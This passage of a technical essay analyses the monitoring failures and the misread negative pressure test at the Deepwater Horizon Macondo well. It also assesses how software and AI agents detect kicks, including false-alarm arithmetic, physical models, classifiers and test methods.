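Sand traps, tanks that let sand settle out of the mud, gradually fill with clean mud that the crew has to move elsewhere. At 8:34 the crew emptied them into the active pits, switched the well's returns from the active pits to a reserve pit, and began filling a trip tank, all at the same time. From then on, changes in the active pit volume reflected mud from the sand traps rather than flow from the well. The returns were going to the reserve pit and the trip tank, and the share that went to the trip tank bypassed the flow meter, so the meter read low. At 8:49 the crew moved the returns again, from pit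 7 to pit 6.

Pit 6 then held the mud that had come back since 8:49, including whatever the reservoir had added. While the pumps were off for the oil test at about 9:10, the crew began emptying the two active pits into pit 6, apparently without first noting its level. After that, nobody could work out how many barrels had come back. The crew probably wanted the active pits ready for cleaning, and Hopkins found that the tank cleaners were due on board at midnight.

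The cranes affected the readings in a different way, by adding noise. One or both were moving from about 8:20 until the explosion. A swinging crane tilts the rig, which shifts the fluid in the pits and the return line. The flow-out trace was visibly rougher than on the day before. A kick can still be visible in noisy readings, but it has to be bigger.

Sending the returns overboard did the most harm. From about 9:10 the fluid went straight into the sea, bypassing the pits, Sperry's flow meter and the gas sensors. Discharging the spacer was part of the plan, but the crew could have sent it to the pits and measured it before dumping it.

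The chief counsel's team had a workaround for each of the six, and none needs software. Most amount to doing one thing at a time. Hopkins saw the overlapping work as evidence of priorities, arguing that people believed the well was sealed and so didn't mind interfering with the mudlogger's monitoring. That seems right. The crew had also spent nearly four hours that afternoon pumping mud to a supply boat, which made the pit levels useless for that period too.

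### Two flow meters and a valve nobody monitored

The return line had two crude flow sensors. Transocean's estimated flow from how far the fluid lifted a paddle hanging in the pipe. Sperry's estimated it from the fluid's depth, which it measured by bouncing sound off the surface. Hopkins pointed out that Sperry's registered flow even when the fluid was standing still, that both needed frequent recalibration, and that Sperry's could not be recalibrated that day because the rig wasn't drilling. He did think both reliably showed changes in flow. The pit sensors were no better, and crews sometimes went back to measuring the level by lowering a nut on a string.

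Where a flow sensor sat on the return line mattered more than how accurate it was. The line forked, with one branch to the pits and the other overboard. Transocean's flow paddle sat before the fork, while Sperry's sensor and the video camera were after it, on the branch to the pits. When the crew opened the overboard valve, the flow bypassed Sperry's sensor and the camera.

No sensor recorded whether that valve was open, which made the flow-out reading at 9:10 ambiguous. The pumps were off, and a healthy well has no flow-out when the pumps are off. But a meter that the fluid bypasses also reads zero, or close to it, even if the well is flowing. With the pumps running, a zero reading is easier to question, because fluid going in and none coming out means either that the returns have gone elsewhere or that the rock is absorbing all of it. With the pumps off, the crew would need to know the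 valve's position to distinguish a healthy well from a bypassed meter.

Sperry's system took pit volumes, pump rates and drill pipe pressure from Transocean's sensors but measured flow-out with its own meter. Only the Sperry feed went ashore. An AI agent attached to it, on the rig or in Houston, would have lacked readings from the one flow meter that could still measure flow from the well.

Hopkins's description of the mudlogger, Keith, as "effectively blind" after 9:10 is fair for volume and flow on Sperry's own instruments. But Keith's screens still showed the drill pipe pressure, which rose while the pumps were off. According to the chief counsel's team, his displays also included a readout of Transocean's numbers, though nobody can say which of them he had up.

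The blowout preventer on the seabed had a similar gap. When the rig sent a command, the preventer returned a signal confirming receipt. The National Academies found no sensors to confirm that the rams had moved or the pipe had been cut, and none to send flow or pressure readings from the preventer to the rig floor. After pressing the button, the crew had to work out from the drill pipe pressure whether the well was shut. An agent that logged "annular preventer closed" based on the confirmation signal would have been wrong for several of the last minutes before the explosion.

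### The commission's case for automation and Hopkins's reply

The commission saw "no apparent reason" why automated alarms and algorithms could not be part of the displays, which people watched for 12 hours at a time. It considered it no longer acceptable to rely on the right person looking at the right data at the right moment and understanding it in the middle of other work.

Its chief counsel's team found that the driller had to set the alarms by hand, a tedious job that people often skipped. Crews typically set no flow alarm because the pumps stop and start so often that it would sound constantly. The displays did not do the volume calculation or subtract the trip tank, though either "could easily be automated". No model ran during the job to show what pressure to expect next.

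Six days before the Macondo blowout, BP's drilling managers saw a presentation about past trouble in wells, which concluded that "early warning indicators were usually present albeit invisible in the mountain of data." BP planned a system called the ERA Advisor, which would monitor live data from shore and generate automated advice, with a first pilot in late 2010. It would cover drilling but not end-of-well work, the phase in which the blowout happened.

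Hopkins quoted the commission's passage with approval but disagreed with its optimism. He argued that these monitoring systems "do not lend themselves to automation" because the meaning of the readings depends on what else is going on, and that the commission's vision would need "radically different and more sophisticated technology". He had good evidence that the readings depend on context, since the Sperry analyst in the joint investigation could not interpret the log until the mudlogger had briefed him at length. Hopkins also concluded that sending the data ashore was of little help unless the people there were often on the phone to the rig.

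His paper contains a better example, though he uses it for another purpose. When the crew first emptied a trip tank, at about 8:30, an excess-flow alarm went off. Keith called the drillers, who told him, truthfully, that they were emptying the tank. Half an hour later they emptied it again, this time with the reservoir flowing, and Keith attributed all the odd flow readings to the tank. More alarms of the same kind would have led to more calls and the same answer.

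Other industries had met this problem before. According to EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, many alarms in nuclear control rooms go off while a plant is changing from one state to another. These alarms mean nothing and can mask the ones that matter. A rig is also changing state throughout a riser displacement.

Hopkins's objection is decisive against the fixed-threshold alarm, which the guideline *Principles for alarm systems design* calls a basic alarm. The guideline also describes aggregated alarms, which combine several states into one, and model-based alarms, which rely on a simulation that runs alongside the process. Whether the objection applies to these two types depends on how much of the context they can access.

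### What a rig can log and what only people know

Much of what else the rig was doing was already in the log. The chief counsel's team worked out the pit switches and trip tank transfers to the minute, largely from Sperry's data, even though the drillers were dead. Software could have done the same in real time.

There is even a way to skip most of the detective work. Add up the fluid in every tank on the rig, and the transfers between them cancel:

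gain = change in all tanks together − seawater drawn in + fluid sent overboard

In the example above, the pits gain 299 barrels, the trip tank loses 60, and the pumps draw in 200, which leaves 39. The result would still be 39 if the crew were filling the trip tank instead. Including the trip tank in the sum would also have prevented the offshore regulator's later mistake about the low flow-out at 8:38, because the missing fluid would have shown up there.

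Adding up the pit readings makes the total noisier than any single reading. The rig had 20 pits, and if each reading wandered independently by 2 barrels, the total would wander by about 9. That total could reveal a change of 39 barrels but not one of 5. The sand traps would need their own level sensor, or mud moving from them into the pits would look like a gain.

The sum breaks down at the flow overboard, because after 9:10 only Transocean's paddle measured it. Even a poor meter has some value here. If the pumps were pushing in 20 barrels a minute and the paddle was wrong by 10%, the error would be 2 barrels a minute, well below the 9 that BP's model estimated the reservoir was supplying during the pause before the pumps restarted. With the pumps off, the meter hardly needs to be accurate.

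| What a monitor needs to know | How anyone knew it at Macondo | Could a rig log it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump strokes | Logged | Yes, and rigs do |
| Levels in pits and trip tanks | Logged | Yes, with some drift |
| Sand traps emptying | Keith phoned a mud engineer | Yes, with a level sensor |
| Overboard valve open or shut | Whoever moved it | Yes, with a position switch |
| Flow going overboard | Transocean's meter, or a look at the line | Yes, if the monitor gets that meter's data |
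| Crane movement | People on deck | Yes, from the crane's controls or a tilt sensor |
| What someone saw at the return line | Word of mouth | Only if that person reports it |
| The next step, and how the crew will do it | Procedures, meetings and the driller's intentions | Partly, from the written plan |
| Why the crew departed from the plan | The driller and the assistant driller | No |

The commission was right about the first six rows. None of them needs artificial intelligence, and position switches and level sensors are ordinary industrial parts. Hopkins's demand for radically different technology was too strong, at least for these rows, since the problem he described was that the rig's owners had not bothered to connect its equipment.

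He does better on the last three. No sensor records that a man walked to the return line, looked for half a minute and saw nothing, or that he looked at the wrong branch. Keith was told in reply that the pumps were coming on gradually, but not why.

It is less obvious how much a monitor needs to know about the crew's intentions. It can count barrels from the pump strokes without knowing why the crew is pumping. It needs the crew's intentions mainly to predict the drill pipe pressure, which depends on what fluid is where in the well. Each 100 feet of 14.2-pound mud that seawater replaces in the column outside the pipe should lower the pressure by about 29 psi (0.052 × 5.6 × 100), so a model that has the plan can calculate the expected pressure in advance and raise an alarm if the actual pressure starts to rise. The chief counsel's team wanted the crew to have something similar on paper, a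 pump schedule with guidance on how far a reading could stray from the expected value.

Plans can be wrong, though. While the crew was preparing the negative pressure test, about 50 barrels of spacer leaked down past the annular preventer, by BP's estimate, so the spacer was no longer where it should have been under the procedure. A model that started from the procedure would have had the fluids in the wrong places, and no instrument would have corrected it. Hopkins's point fully holds here, because some of the context was missing from the log and nobody knew it either.

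### What an agent needs, and what it should report when it can't see

At minimum, an agent needs a feed from every tank, the pump strokes, both flow meters, the position of every valve that can divert the returns, and some measure of the rig's tilt. It should also have the written plan, updated as the crew changes it. Connecting an agent to whatever data stream already exists costs much less, but at Macondo that stream lacked the valve position and the better-placed flow meter.

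When an agent is given an explanation for a reading, it should check how much of the reading the explanation accounts for. This matters most for agents built on language models, because they can take in a phone call or a typed note. Suppose one had asked about the flow at 9:00 and received the reply "we're emptying the trip tank". The reply would have been true, but an agent that recorded it as the cause and closed the query would have repeated Keith's mistake. The tank accounted for only 60 of the 99 unexplained barrels, so the agent should have asked where the other 39 came from.

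When the crew diverts the returns, the agent has to stop reporting readings from the indicators it has lost. At 9:10 it could sensibly have reported that pit volume, gas and Sperry's flow-out were no longer available, that the driller's flow meter and the drill pipe pressure still were, and that the pressure was rising with the pumps off. It could have added that, at BP's figure of 9 barrels a minute, 180 barrels might come in unnoticed during 20 minutes without a measurement. "No kick detected" would have been true for much of that time, but about as dangerous as Keith's report of no flow.

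Most of this was foreseeable at 8:00. The chief counsel's team thought the meeting before the job should have warned the people monitoring the well that pit gain and flow-out would be compromised or unavailable. An agent given the procedure could have listed when each indicator would stop being reliable, and the crew could have chosen to send the spacer to the pits first. The National Academies recommended that only a senior officer be able to approve switching off an alarm. Opening the overboard valve disabled several indicators at once, so it would make sense to require the same approval for that.

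A crew can also remove whatever is obscuring a reading. At 9:41 one of the trip tanks suddenly gained about 12 barrels, and the chief counsel's team thought the crew had probably sent the returns there to see whether the riser was still flowing. In a 2011 summary of its own investigation, Transocean credited the drill crew with detecting the influx that way. Mud was reaching the rig floor at about the same time, so Transocean may have given the crew too much credit. But it was a good test, and the crew could have run it at 9:08, when the pumps first stopped.

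## How software detects a kick, and how often it raises a false alarm

Software can do the calculations that the Macondo crew apparently skipped, and it can repeat them every second. Earlier warnings would help on many other wells too. Per Holand, a Norwegian researcher who has catalogued kicks for the US offshore regulator, studied losses of well control around the world between 2000 and 2014. Most of the losses during drilling, completion (preparing a well to produce) and workover (repairing one) happened because people noticed the kick too late, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Identifies Early Kick Detection to Prevent Loss of Well Control* (2017).

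A detector also has to avoid false alarms. Because kicks are rare, a program that catches 98% of them can still raise about 40 false alarms for every true one.

### Fixed limits

A fixed-threshold alarm might sound when the pits gain 10 barrels, or when flow-out exceeds flow-in by 2 barrels a minute. For a limit on volume, the delay is easy to calculate:

time to alarm = limit ÷ rate of influx

By BP's estimate, the reservoir at Macondo was adding about 4 barrels a minute between 8:58 and 9:08 p.m. An alarm set at 10 barrels would have sounded after two and a half minutes, if the software had already accounted for the seawater and the trip tank. An alarm with a lower limit sounds sooner, but smaller instrument errors can set it off. If the pumps move 20 barrels a minute and the return-line meter reads 5% high, a well with no kick appears to gain a barrel a minute, and the 10-barrel alarm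 sounds after ten minutes.

Stopping and starting the pumps causes more trouble than meter errors do. The crew stops the pumps for every connection, when it adds another length of pipe. Flow-in drops to zero at once, but flow-out takes minutes to die away, so an alarm with a tight limit on the difference goes off every time. That is why crews typically leave that limit unset, as the chief counsel's team found.

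Muting the alarm for a few minutes after the pumps stop could hide real kicks. While mud is being pumped, its friction against the walls of the well adds to the pressure at the bottom. When the pumps stop, that extra pressure disappears, and a well that was only just in balance can begin to flow. *Deepwater Kicks and BOP Performance* (Holand and Skalle, 2001), the study of 48 kicks that the chief counsel's team cited, found that crews had noticed eight of them while making a connection, when the pumps are off.

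### Comparison with a physical model

Engineers enter the well's dimensions and each fluid's density and position into a physical model, which uses the live pump rate to calculate the expected flow and pressure from moment to moment. The alarm depends on the gap between the expected and measured values, so it allows for the pumps stopping. At Macondo, the drill pipe pressure should have kept falling after 9:01 but had risen 100 psi by 9:08, so the gap would have been more than 100 psi.

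No model matches a real well exactly, so many of them correct themselves with each new measurement. A Kalman filter, a standard method for this, moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction (its typical error, squared) and R is the variance of the gauge. Suppose the model predicts 1,250 psi with a typical error of 20 psi, and the gauge reads 1,350 psi with a typical error of 30 psi. Then K is 400 ÷ 1,300, or 0.31, and the new estimate is about 1,281 psi.

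This correction carries a risk, because a slow kick looks much like a small error in the model. Each update narrows the gap that the alarm depends on, so the filter can adjust to the kick and the alarm may not sound. Engineers address this by having the filter estimate the rate of influx as well, so that a persistent gap appears as flow from the rock. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kick-prediction framework predicts offshore loss of well control* (2026) describes such a system from Louisiana State University, Blade Energy Partners and Intellicess. It estimates how fast fluid is entering the well and how much has come in, which no gauge on the rig measures directly.

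A physical model fails when its starting information is wrong, as it would have been at Macondo after the spacer leaked. It also raises false alarms when the readings are noisy, as the Louisiana researchers found.

### Classifiers trained on past data

A trained classifier learns from old records in which engineers have labelled each moment as "kick" or "no kick", and it needs no physical model of the well. On a live well, it classifies each moment using the readings from the last few seconds or minutes.

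It is hard to find enough kicks to train a classifier on, because real records are mostly confidential. *DataDRILL* (Arifeen, Petrovski and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides a public data set made on a rig simulator in Aberdeen. The simulated drilling took 13 to 15 minutes per scenario. In the kick scenario, the bit entered a gas layer at 8,223 psi while the mud exerted only 7,006 psi. The data set is a useful starting point for research, as Arifeen and colleagues intended, but a classifier trained on it alone would learn from only one kind of kick, with the pumps running at constant speed.

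An autoencoder is a neural network that gets by without any kicks. Engineers train it on healthy wells only, to squeeze a stretch of readings into a few numbers and then rebuild the readings from those numbers. It becomes good at rebuilding healthy data and stays bad at rebuilding anything else, so the error is the warning sign:

error = average of (reading − rebuilt reading)²

A large error means the data are unfamiliar. A kick can cause this, but so can a failing sensor or a job missing from the training records.

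Classifiers and physical models still need a fixed alarm limit. Someone has to choose how large an error, gap or probability should set off the alarm, and that choice involves the same tradeoff between late warnings and false ones.

### Why managed pressure drilling makes small flows visible

On an ordinary rig, the mud comes back through an open pipe that is only partly full, so sensors can only roughly estimate the flow. In managed pressure drilling (MPD), the crew seals the top of the well around the drill pipe and sends the mud back through a closed line. This line can hold an accurate flow meter and a choke, which is an adjustable valve that controls the pressure in the well.

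Comparing flow-in with flow-out can't reveal a kick smaller than the meter's error. At 20 barrels a minute, cutting that error from 10% to 1% lowers the smallest detectable influx from 2 barrels a minute to 0.2. When the pumps stop, the crew can also close the choke a little to replace the lost friction pressure, so the pressure at the bottom hardly changes and less mud seeps back out of the rock. This makes a kick less likely and removes some of the harmless flow that sets off alarms.

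*Automatic well control system designed to remove guesswork in kick detection*, Mazerov's report from a 2013 conference, describes tests by Statoil (now Equinor). On a test loop of pipe, Statoil's software detected injected gas in less than a minute. Within two minutes, the driller had confirmed the alarm, stopped the pump and shut in the well.

MPD also gives the software more variables to account for. Ann Davies, BP's senior vice president for wells, told JPT in early 2026 that this was why training the company's algorithm for MPD had taken longer. A crew can still route the returns around the meter, as the crew did at Macondo.

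### What the accuracy figures measure

Davies also said that BP's early kick-detection algorithms were about 90% accurate, even without MPD. Half a year earlier, Murray Auchincloss, then BP's chief executive, had told a conference in Vienna that the company's AI detected kicks on production wells with 98% accuracy, according to S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects* (2025). Neither article explains what BP counted to get these figures. They may be for different algorithms or wells, or may be based on different measures.

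"Accuracy" in this field can stand for any of several quantities, and they differ enormously:

- accuracy proper = readings classified correctly ÷ all readings
- recall = kick readings that set off the alarm ÷ all kick readings
- precision = alarms during a kick ÷ all alarms
- false alarm rate = normal readings that set off the alarm ÷ all normal readings

Nobody outside BP can tell from the published numbers whether its 90% figure is precision, recall or accuracy in the strict sense. If it is precision, nine alarms in ten are real and the algorithm is excellent. If it is recall, the algorithm misses one kick in ten and could still raise false alarms constantly. If it is accuracy, the algorithm is close to worthless, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99.9% of the time. That last reading is unlikely, because BP has hundreds of engineers who know this and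 it uses the algorithms worldwide.

*Intelligent Kick Warning Model Based on Machine Learning* (2025) compared four kinds of classifier on data from two small laboratory rigs at Memorial University of Newfoundland. The researchers trained the classifiers on the larger rig and tested them on the smaller one, where compressed air simulated the kick. Each run lasted about two minutes, and the air entered after 70 seconds. The best model was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. It raised the alarm 1.3 seconds after the air entered.

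The paper's abstract lists an accuracy of 0.968, a missed-alarm rate of 0.06 and a false alarm rate of 0.11 for this model. These figures can't all come from the same test. With those error rates, the model would classify 94% of kick readings and 89% of normal readings correctly, so its overall accuracy must fall between 89% and 94%. The body of the paper has consistent figures, with an accuracy of 0.952, a missed-alarm rate of 0.064 and a false alarm rate of 0.035.

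Even the consistent figures are hard to apply to a rig, because a kick was under way for nearly half of each laboratory run. The timing of the errors is more informative, since the trained classifier's false alarms all came at the start of a run, while the equipment was getting up to speed. The researchers compare this to pumps restarting after a stop, which is also what leads crews to leave their flow alarms unset.

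Laboratory scores were already high in 2021, when *Machine learning for deepwater drilling* (Yin, Yang and colleagues) reported 91.6% accuracy, 0.93 precision and a delay of 2 to 7 seconds on data from a pilot-scale rig. Field results are scarcer. JPT cites a 2025 finding that only 15% of organisations have moved AI projects from research and pilots into live operations.

*Autoencoders for Early Kick Detection* (Lima, Copetti and colleagues) reports the most realistic recent test, by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and its university partners. The test used 730 hours of records from eight offshore operations, up to the first half of 2025. The team trained autoencoders on neighbouring wells without kicks. The best one detected every kick in the records, cut the historical rate of false kicks by 31%, and raised the alarm an average of about 100 minutes before the matching operational reports.

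The records contained only two kicks. A detector that caught half of all kicks would catch both of them one time in four, so "100% recall" is much weaker evidence than it looks. The 100-minute figure should also be read with caution, because the driller can know about a kick before the operational report records it. The false-kick figure is probably the most reliable, since it is based on hundreds of hours of ordinary work, but a 31% cut would still leave 138 of every 200 false alarms.

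The Louisiana researchers caused kicks in a real 5,163-foot test well by pumping nitrogen into the bottom while circulating mud, so they knew exactly when each kick began. The physical model detected the gas about ten minutes after the injection started, but then raised several false alarms over the next few hours. A statistical detector, which looks for sudden shifts in the readings, also tended to mistake normal changes for kicks. The combined system, which added optical fibre running down the well to sense where the gas was, raised far fewer false alarms. It detected every kick in 19 further scenarios from earlier experiments and a drilling simulator.

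Ten minutes is much longer than 1.3 seconds, and a deep well is more like the Louisiana well than the laboratory rig. The test was also easier in one respect, because the mud was moving at only 100 gallons (2.4 barrels) a minute, a very low rate for a deepwater rig, so any extra flow stood out.

### Why most alarms are false

Holand and Skalle counted 48 kicks over 4,009 days with a blowout preventer on the wellhead. That is one kick every 83.5 days, or about every 2,000 hours. A rig should expect about five kicks in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, of work.

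Suppose a program takes one reading an hour and each kick shows up in one reading. It sounds for 98% of kick readings and, by mistake, for 2% of normal ones. The five kicks produce 4.9 alarms on average. The 9,995 normal readings produce 200. Only about one alarm in 42 is real, although the program classifies 98% of readings correctly. The general formula, which statisticians know as Bayes' theorem, is:

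precision = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the recall, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of readings that fall during a kick, in this case 0.0005. Because p is so small, the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on f. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to drop from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,000. Raising s from 98% to 100% would hardly change the share of real alarms.

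As drilling improves and kicks become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Holand and Awan (2012), in *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks*, repeated the count for Gulf wells begun between 2007 and 2009 and found one kick every 186 days, less than half the earlier frequency. If the same program monitored those wells, about one in 90 of its alarms would be for a real kick.

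A false alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the program checks for a kick. At a rate of 2% per reading, a crew hears a false alarm about every two days if the program takes a reading every hour, and more than one an hour if it takes a reading every minute. A laboratory rate of 3.5% per reading, with a reading every second, would produce about two false alarms a minute if it held on a rig.

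An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having. If the crew answered each of the 200 false alarms with a 15-minute flow check, it would spend 50 hours on them in 14 months, or roughly $2 million at Macondo's daily cost. Holand and Skalle found that bringing a single kick under control took two days on average, so preventing one bad kick would save enough to cover the checks. But crews' habit of leaving flow alarms unset suggests that they would stop tolerating false alarms well before the checks cost more than they saved. The same program could never be allowed to close the blowout preventer on its own, because it would close it needlessly 40 times for each necessary closure.

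### Longer windows and agreement between sensors

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before sounding one. A program can wait for two abnormal readings in a row, or for two different sensors to agree. If their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, while recall falls only from 98% to 96%.

| Rule (10,000 hourly readings) | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
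|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 5 kicks | 4.9 | 200 | 2.4% |
| One reading, 2.2 kicks (the 2007–2009 rate) | 2.2 | 200 | 1.1% |
| One reading, 90% recall and 10% false alarms | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 5.0 | 396 | 1.2% |
| Both must agree, independent mistakes | 4.8 | 4 | 55% |
| Both must agree, half the mistakes shared | 4.8 | 100 | 4.6% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the mistakes are independent, and on a rig they often aren't. Emptying a trip tank at Macondo raised flow-out and pit volume together, so requiring both sensors to indicate a kick would not have helped. Drill pipe pressure would have been a better second signal because the trip tank doesn't affect it. The Louisiana system gets its improvement by combining a physical calculation, a statistical test and a fibre in the well, which are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason.

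Longer windows have the same weakness. Averaging four readings halves random noise, but it doesn't filter out the effect of a tank that takes six minutes to empty. Waiting for more readings also delays the alarm. At Macondo, gas reached the riser about 46 minutes after the well began to flow, so requiring two hourly readings in a row would have been useless. With readings every second, a program could have waited five minutes and still left the crew about 40 minutes before the gas reached the riser.

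Outside drilling, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes in software that checks whether the data feeding a machine-learning model have changed. One popular method raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when each batch held fewer than 200 samples, and on far fewer days when batches were larger. A stricter threshold cut false alarms substantially for three other methods, but they detected fewer real changes. One of them had few false alarms mainly because it detected almost nothing.

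A program can also raise fewer false alarms if it has information about what the crew is doing. The Louisiana system uses language software to convert the driller's notes into tags such as "connection" or "circulation". When a data channel drops out, the system displays a warning that it has less data and changes its thresholds. This would have been valuable on the *Deepwater Horizon* after 9:10 if someone had written the notes.

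### Kicks outside drilling

Most of the kick data that software can learn from comes from drilling. Of the 48 kicks Holand and Skalle studied, 42 happened during ordinary drilling work, including making connections, circulating mud and pulling out pipe. The only kick during abandonment happened while the crew was displacing the mud in the riser, the same job as at Macondo.

Holand and Awan's 81 later kicks include one more during a riser displacement, on a well that the crew was plugging back. That makes two of the 129 kicks in the two studies. This is a small share, but a displacement takes hours and drilling a well takes weeks. If each of the 342 wells had one five-hour displacement, the two kicks came in 1,710 hours, or one every 855 hours, compared with about one every 3,500 hours for all work in the two studies. The five hours are a guess, and two kicks are far too few to establish a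 rate, but the figures give no reason to think that displacement is safe. In December 2009, four months before Macondo, oil and gas reached the drill floor of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, while the crew was replacing mud with seawater.

Companies had a commercial reason to concentrate on drilling. BP aimed the ERA Advisor at drilling after reviews in 2007 and 2008 found that crews varied in how well they spotted trouble while drilling. According to the presentation its drilling managers saw six days before the blowout, problems in the hole, such as stuck pipe and unstable rock, caused half of the lost time in offshore drilling. A senior manager on Macondo called these problems "low hanging fruit", according to the chief counsel's team. The final displacement of a finished well offered no such savings. BP's current algorithms may cover displacement, but the examples Davies gave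 JPT were about drilling.

A detector trained only on drilling could miss a kick during a displacement, or raise a false alarm before one. A classifier that relies on torque and weight on bit could have missed the kick at Macondo, because the bit wasn't drilling and those readings wouldn't have helped. It might also have been trained to associate a kick with falling drill pipe pressure, when at Macondo the pressure rose first. An autoencoder trained on healthy drilling would more likely have raised an alarm at 8:02, because seawater going down, mud coming up and steadily filling pits would have differed from its training data. That was almost an hour before the kick, so the crew would have had good reason to switch the detector off.

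A physical model has less trouble with rare operations, because the formula for the weight of a column of fluid is the same for every job. That is a strong argument for calculating what to expect in those operations instead of learning it from examples.

### Replaying accident records

Engineers often test a detector by running it on the log of a well that went wrong. *Intelligent Kick Warning Model Based on Machine Learning* reports one such test, in which the model raised an alarm two minutes before the logged time of the kick in a real well. Exebenus tested its stuck-pipe software the same way.

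Like the Exebenus test, a replay of one bad well doesn't show how often the detector would sound on a healthy one, which is the more important question given the arithmetic above. Because the engineers already know what happened, they can also adjust a threshold until the alarm comes early. Even without such adjustments, a program can easily use data that the driller didn't have yet, for example by smoothing each reading with the readings on both sides of it or scaling it by the average for the whole night. The chief counsel's team gave a similar warning that studying a finished log, as it had done, is quite different from watching the trend lines develop. The reversal of drill pipe pressure at 9:01 is plain on the full chart, but at 9:02 it would have looked like a small fluctuation.

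A fairer replay would fix every setting beforehand, feed in the data second by second and include all the healthy wells from the same period. Lima and colleagues came closer to this than most by using 730 hours of records and counting false kicks. The replay should also include healthy displacements, with the tank transfers and cranes, because a Macondo detector would have to avoid false alarms in those conditions.

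Replaying recorded data cannot provide enough kicks to test a detector well. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one kick in ten, engineers would need it to catch 29 out of 29. At one kick every 186 days, a single rig would take about 15 years to have 29 kicks. At the rate in Holand's two studies, it would take more than 700 years to have 29 during riser displacement. Simulators and test wells are the only practical source of that many kicks, but the simulated kicks will be only as varied as their designers think to make them.

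Testing a detector on the Macondo log is still worthwhile because it can rule the detector out. A program that raises no alarm between 9:08 and 9:14, while the pressure climbs by about 250 psi with the pumps off, isn't fit for the job, whatever it scores elsewhere. An alarm at 9:09 is only weak evidence that a program works, because the correct reading of the log has been public since 2011 and the developers could have tuned the program to it.

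## How a crew explained away a failed test, and whether an AI agent would do the same

By late in the afternoon of 20 April 2010, the Macondo crew had lowered the pressure in the well to test whether the cement at the bottom would hold, and three times the pressure had come back after they released it. A kick detector would have added little to what they knew. The crew and BP's well site leaders discussed the pressure for more than an hour and settled on a harmless explanation that was wrong.

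### What a pass looks like

The well had already passed two other pressure tests that day. In one, the crew pumped fluid into the closed casing until the pressure reached 2,700 psi, and the pressure held for 30 minutes. This showed that the casing could keep pressure in, but only the negative pressure test could check the cement at the bottom, which was all that would keep the reservoir out once the mud was gone.

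For this test the crew pumped seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud up past the blowout preventer, then closed the annular preventer around the pipe so that the mud in the riser no longer pressed on the well. The next step was to open a valve at the top of the drill pipe, release the trapped pressure, close the valve and wait. In a sealed well the gauge stays at zero. If the pressure builds again, or fluid keeps flowing with the valve open, something is entering the well.

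Anyone can work out the trapped pressure beforehand. It is the weight of the heavy fluid outside the pipe minus the weight of the seawater inside it, and the CSB did the sum for the crew's plan:

- mud: 0.052 × 14.2 × 3,746 feet = 2,766 psi
- spacer: 0.052 × 16 × 1,255 feet = 1,044 psi
- seawater: 0.052 × 8.55 × 5,001 feet = 2,223 psi
- trapped pressure: 2,766 + 1,044 − 2,223 = 1,587 psi

The gauge read 2,325 psi, most likely because the rig's pump moved less fluid per stroke than the procedure assumed, which left some of the spacer below the preventer. The crew could have opened the preventer and pumped more seawater. But the chief counsel's team at the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found no sign that anyone in the drill shack had calculated what pressure to expect, so the crew had nothing to compare the reading with.

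The crew then released the pressure three times.

| Time (p.m.) | Lowest drill pipe pressure | Fluid that came back | Pressure after closing the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:58 | 260 psi | 23 to 25 barrels, by most accounts | 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 | 0 psi | 15 barrels | 773 psi and rising |
| About 5:53, through the kill line | Almost 0 psi | 3 to 15 barrels | 1,400 psi |

A sealed well would have returned three to five barrels.

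The crew found an innocent explanation for the first pressure build-up. At about 5:10 they saw that the fluid in the riser was dropping and worked out that the annular preventer was leaking. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's manager on the rig, had them tighten it. They topped up the riser with 20 to 25 barrels of mud, and the level then held. This was good troubleshooting, and it meant the next release could show whether the leak was the whole cause. If it had been, the pressure would have stayed at zero, but it rose again. The 1,400 psi that followed the third release was roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the way.

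### The "bladder effect"

Bob Kaluza, the day-shift well site leader, had been away from the rig floor for much of this, and Vidrine was about to take over from him. In the drill shack, the two men discussed the 1,400 psi pressure with the toolpusher Anderson, the driller Revette, his assistant Curtis, and Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader.

By the BP men's accounts, Anderson attributed the 1,400 psi to a bladder effect. He said the heavy mud and spacer in the riser were pressing down on the closed annular preventer, and its rubber was passing the pressure to the well below. "This happens all the time," he told them. Revette said he had seen it too. Lambert asked about it and accepted the answer. Kaluza reasoned that if Anderson had seen it so often, it must be real. Vidrine kept talking about the pressure for so long that the crew found it funny.

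All of this comes from BP's side. Anderson, Revette and Curtis died that night, Transocean has challenged BP's version, and the CSB considers it still disputed who accepted the theory. But the chief counsel's team found that the three BP accounts agreed with each other and that no evidence contradicted them. Kaluza defended the theory in an email to BP's management after the blowout, so he, at least, seems to have believed it.

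Every expert the team consulted said that no such effect exists, but the idea isn't stupid. If the rubber had passed on the full weight of the fluid in the riser, the drill-pipe pressure would have been about 1,600 psi by the calculation above, the same as if the preventer were open. Anyone who checked only the size of the number would have thought 1,400 psi was close enough.

The theory does not account for the volume of fluid that came out. To restore the pressure after the second release, the rubber would have had to bulge downwards and fill the space left by the 15 barrels (630 gallons) released. Mud would have followed it down, lowering the level in the riser. The level was steady, so the fluid was not coming from the riser. The only other source was the reservoir.

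Vidrine wanted another test, this time on the kill line, where BP's permit said it would take place. The crew filled the line, opened it, got back less than a barrel, and watched it for 30 minutes from about 7:15. Nothing flowed and no pressure built up. The drill pipe still read 1,400 psi.

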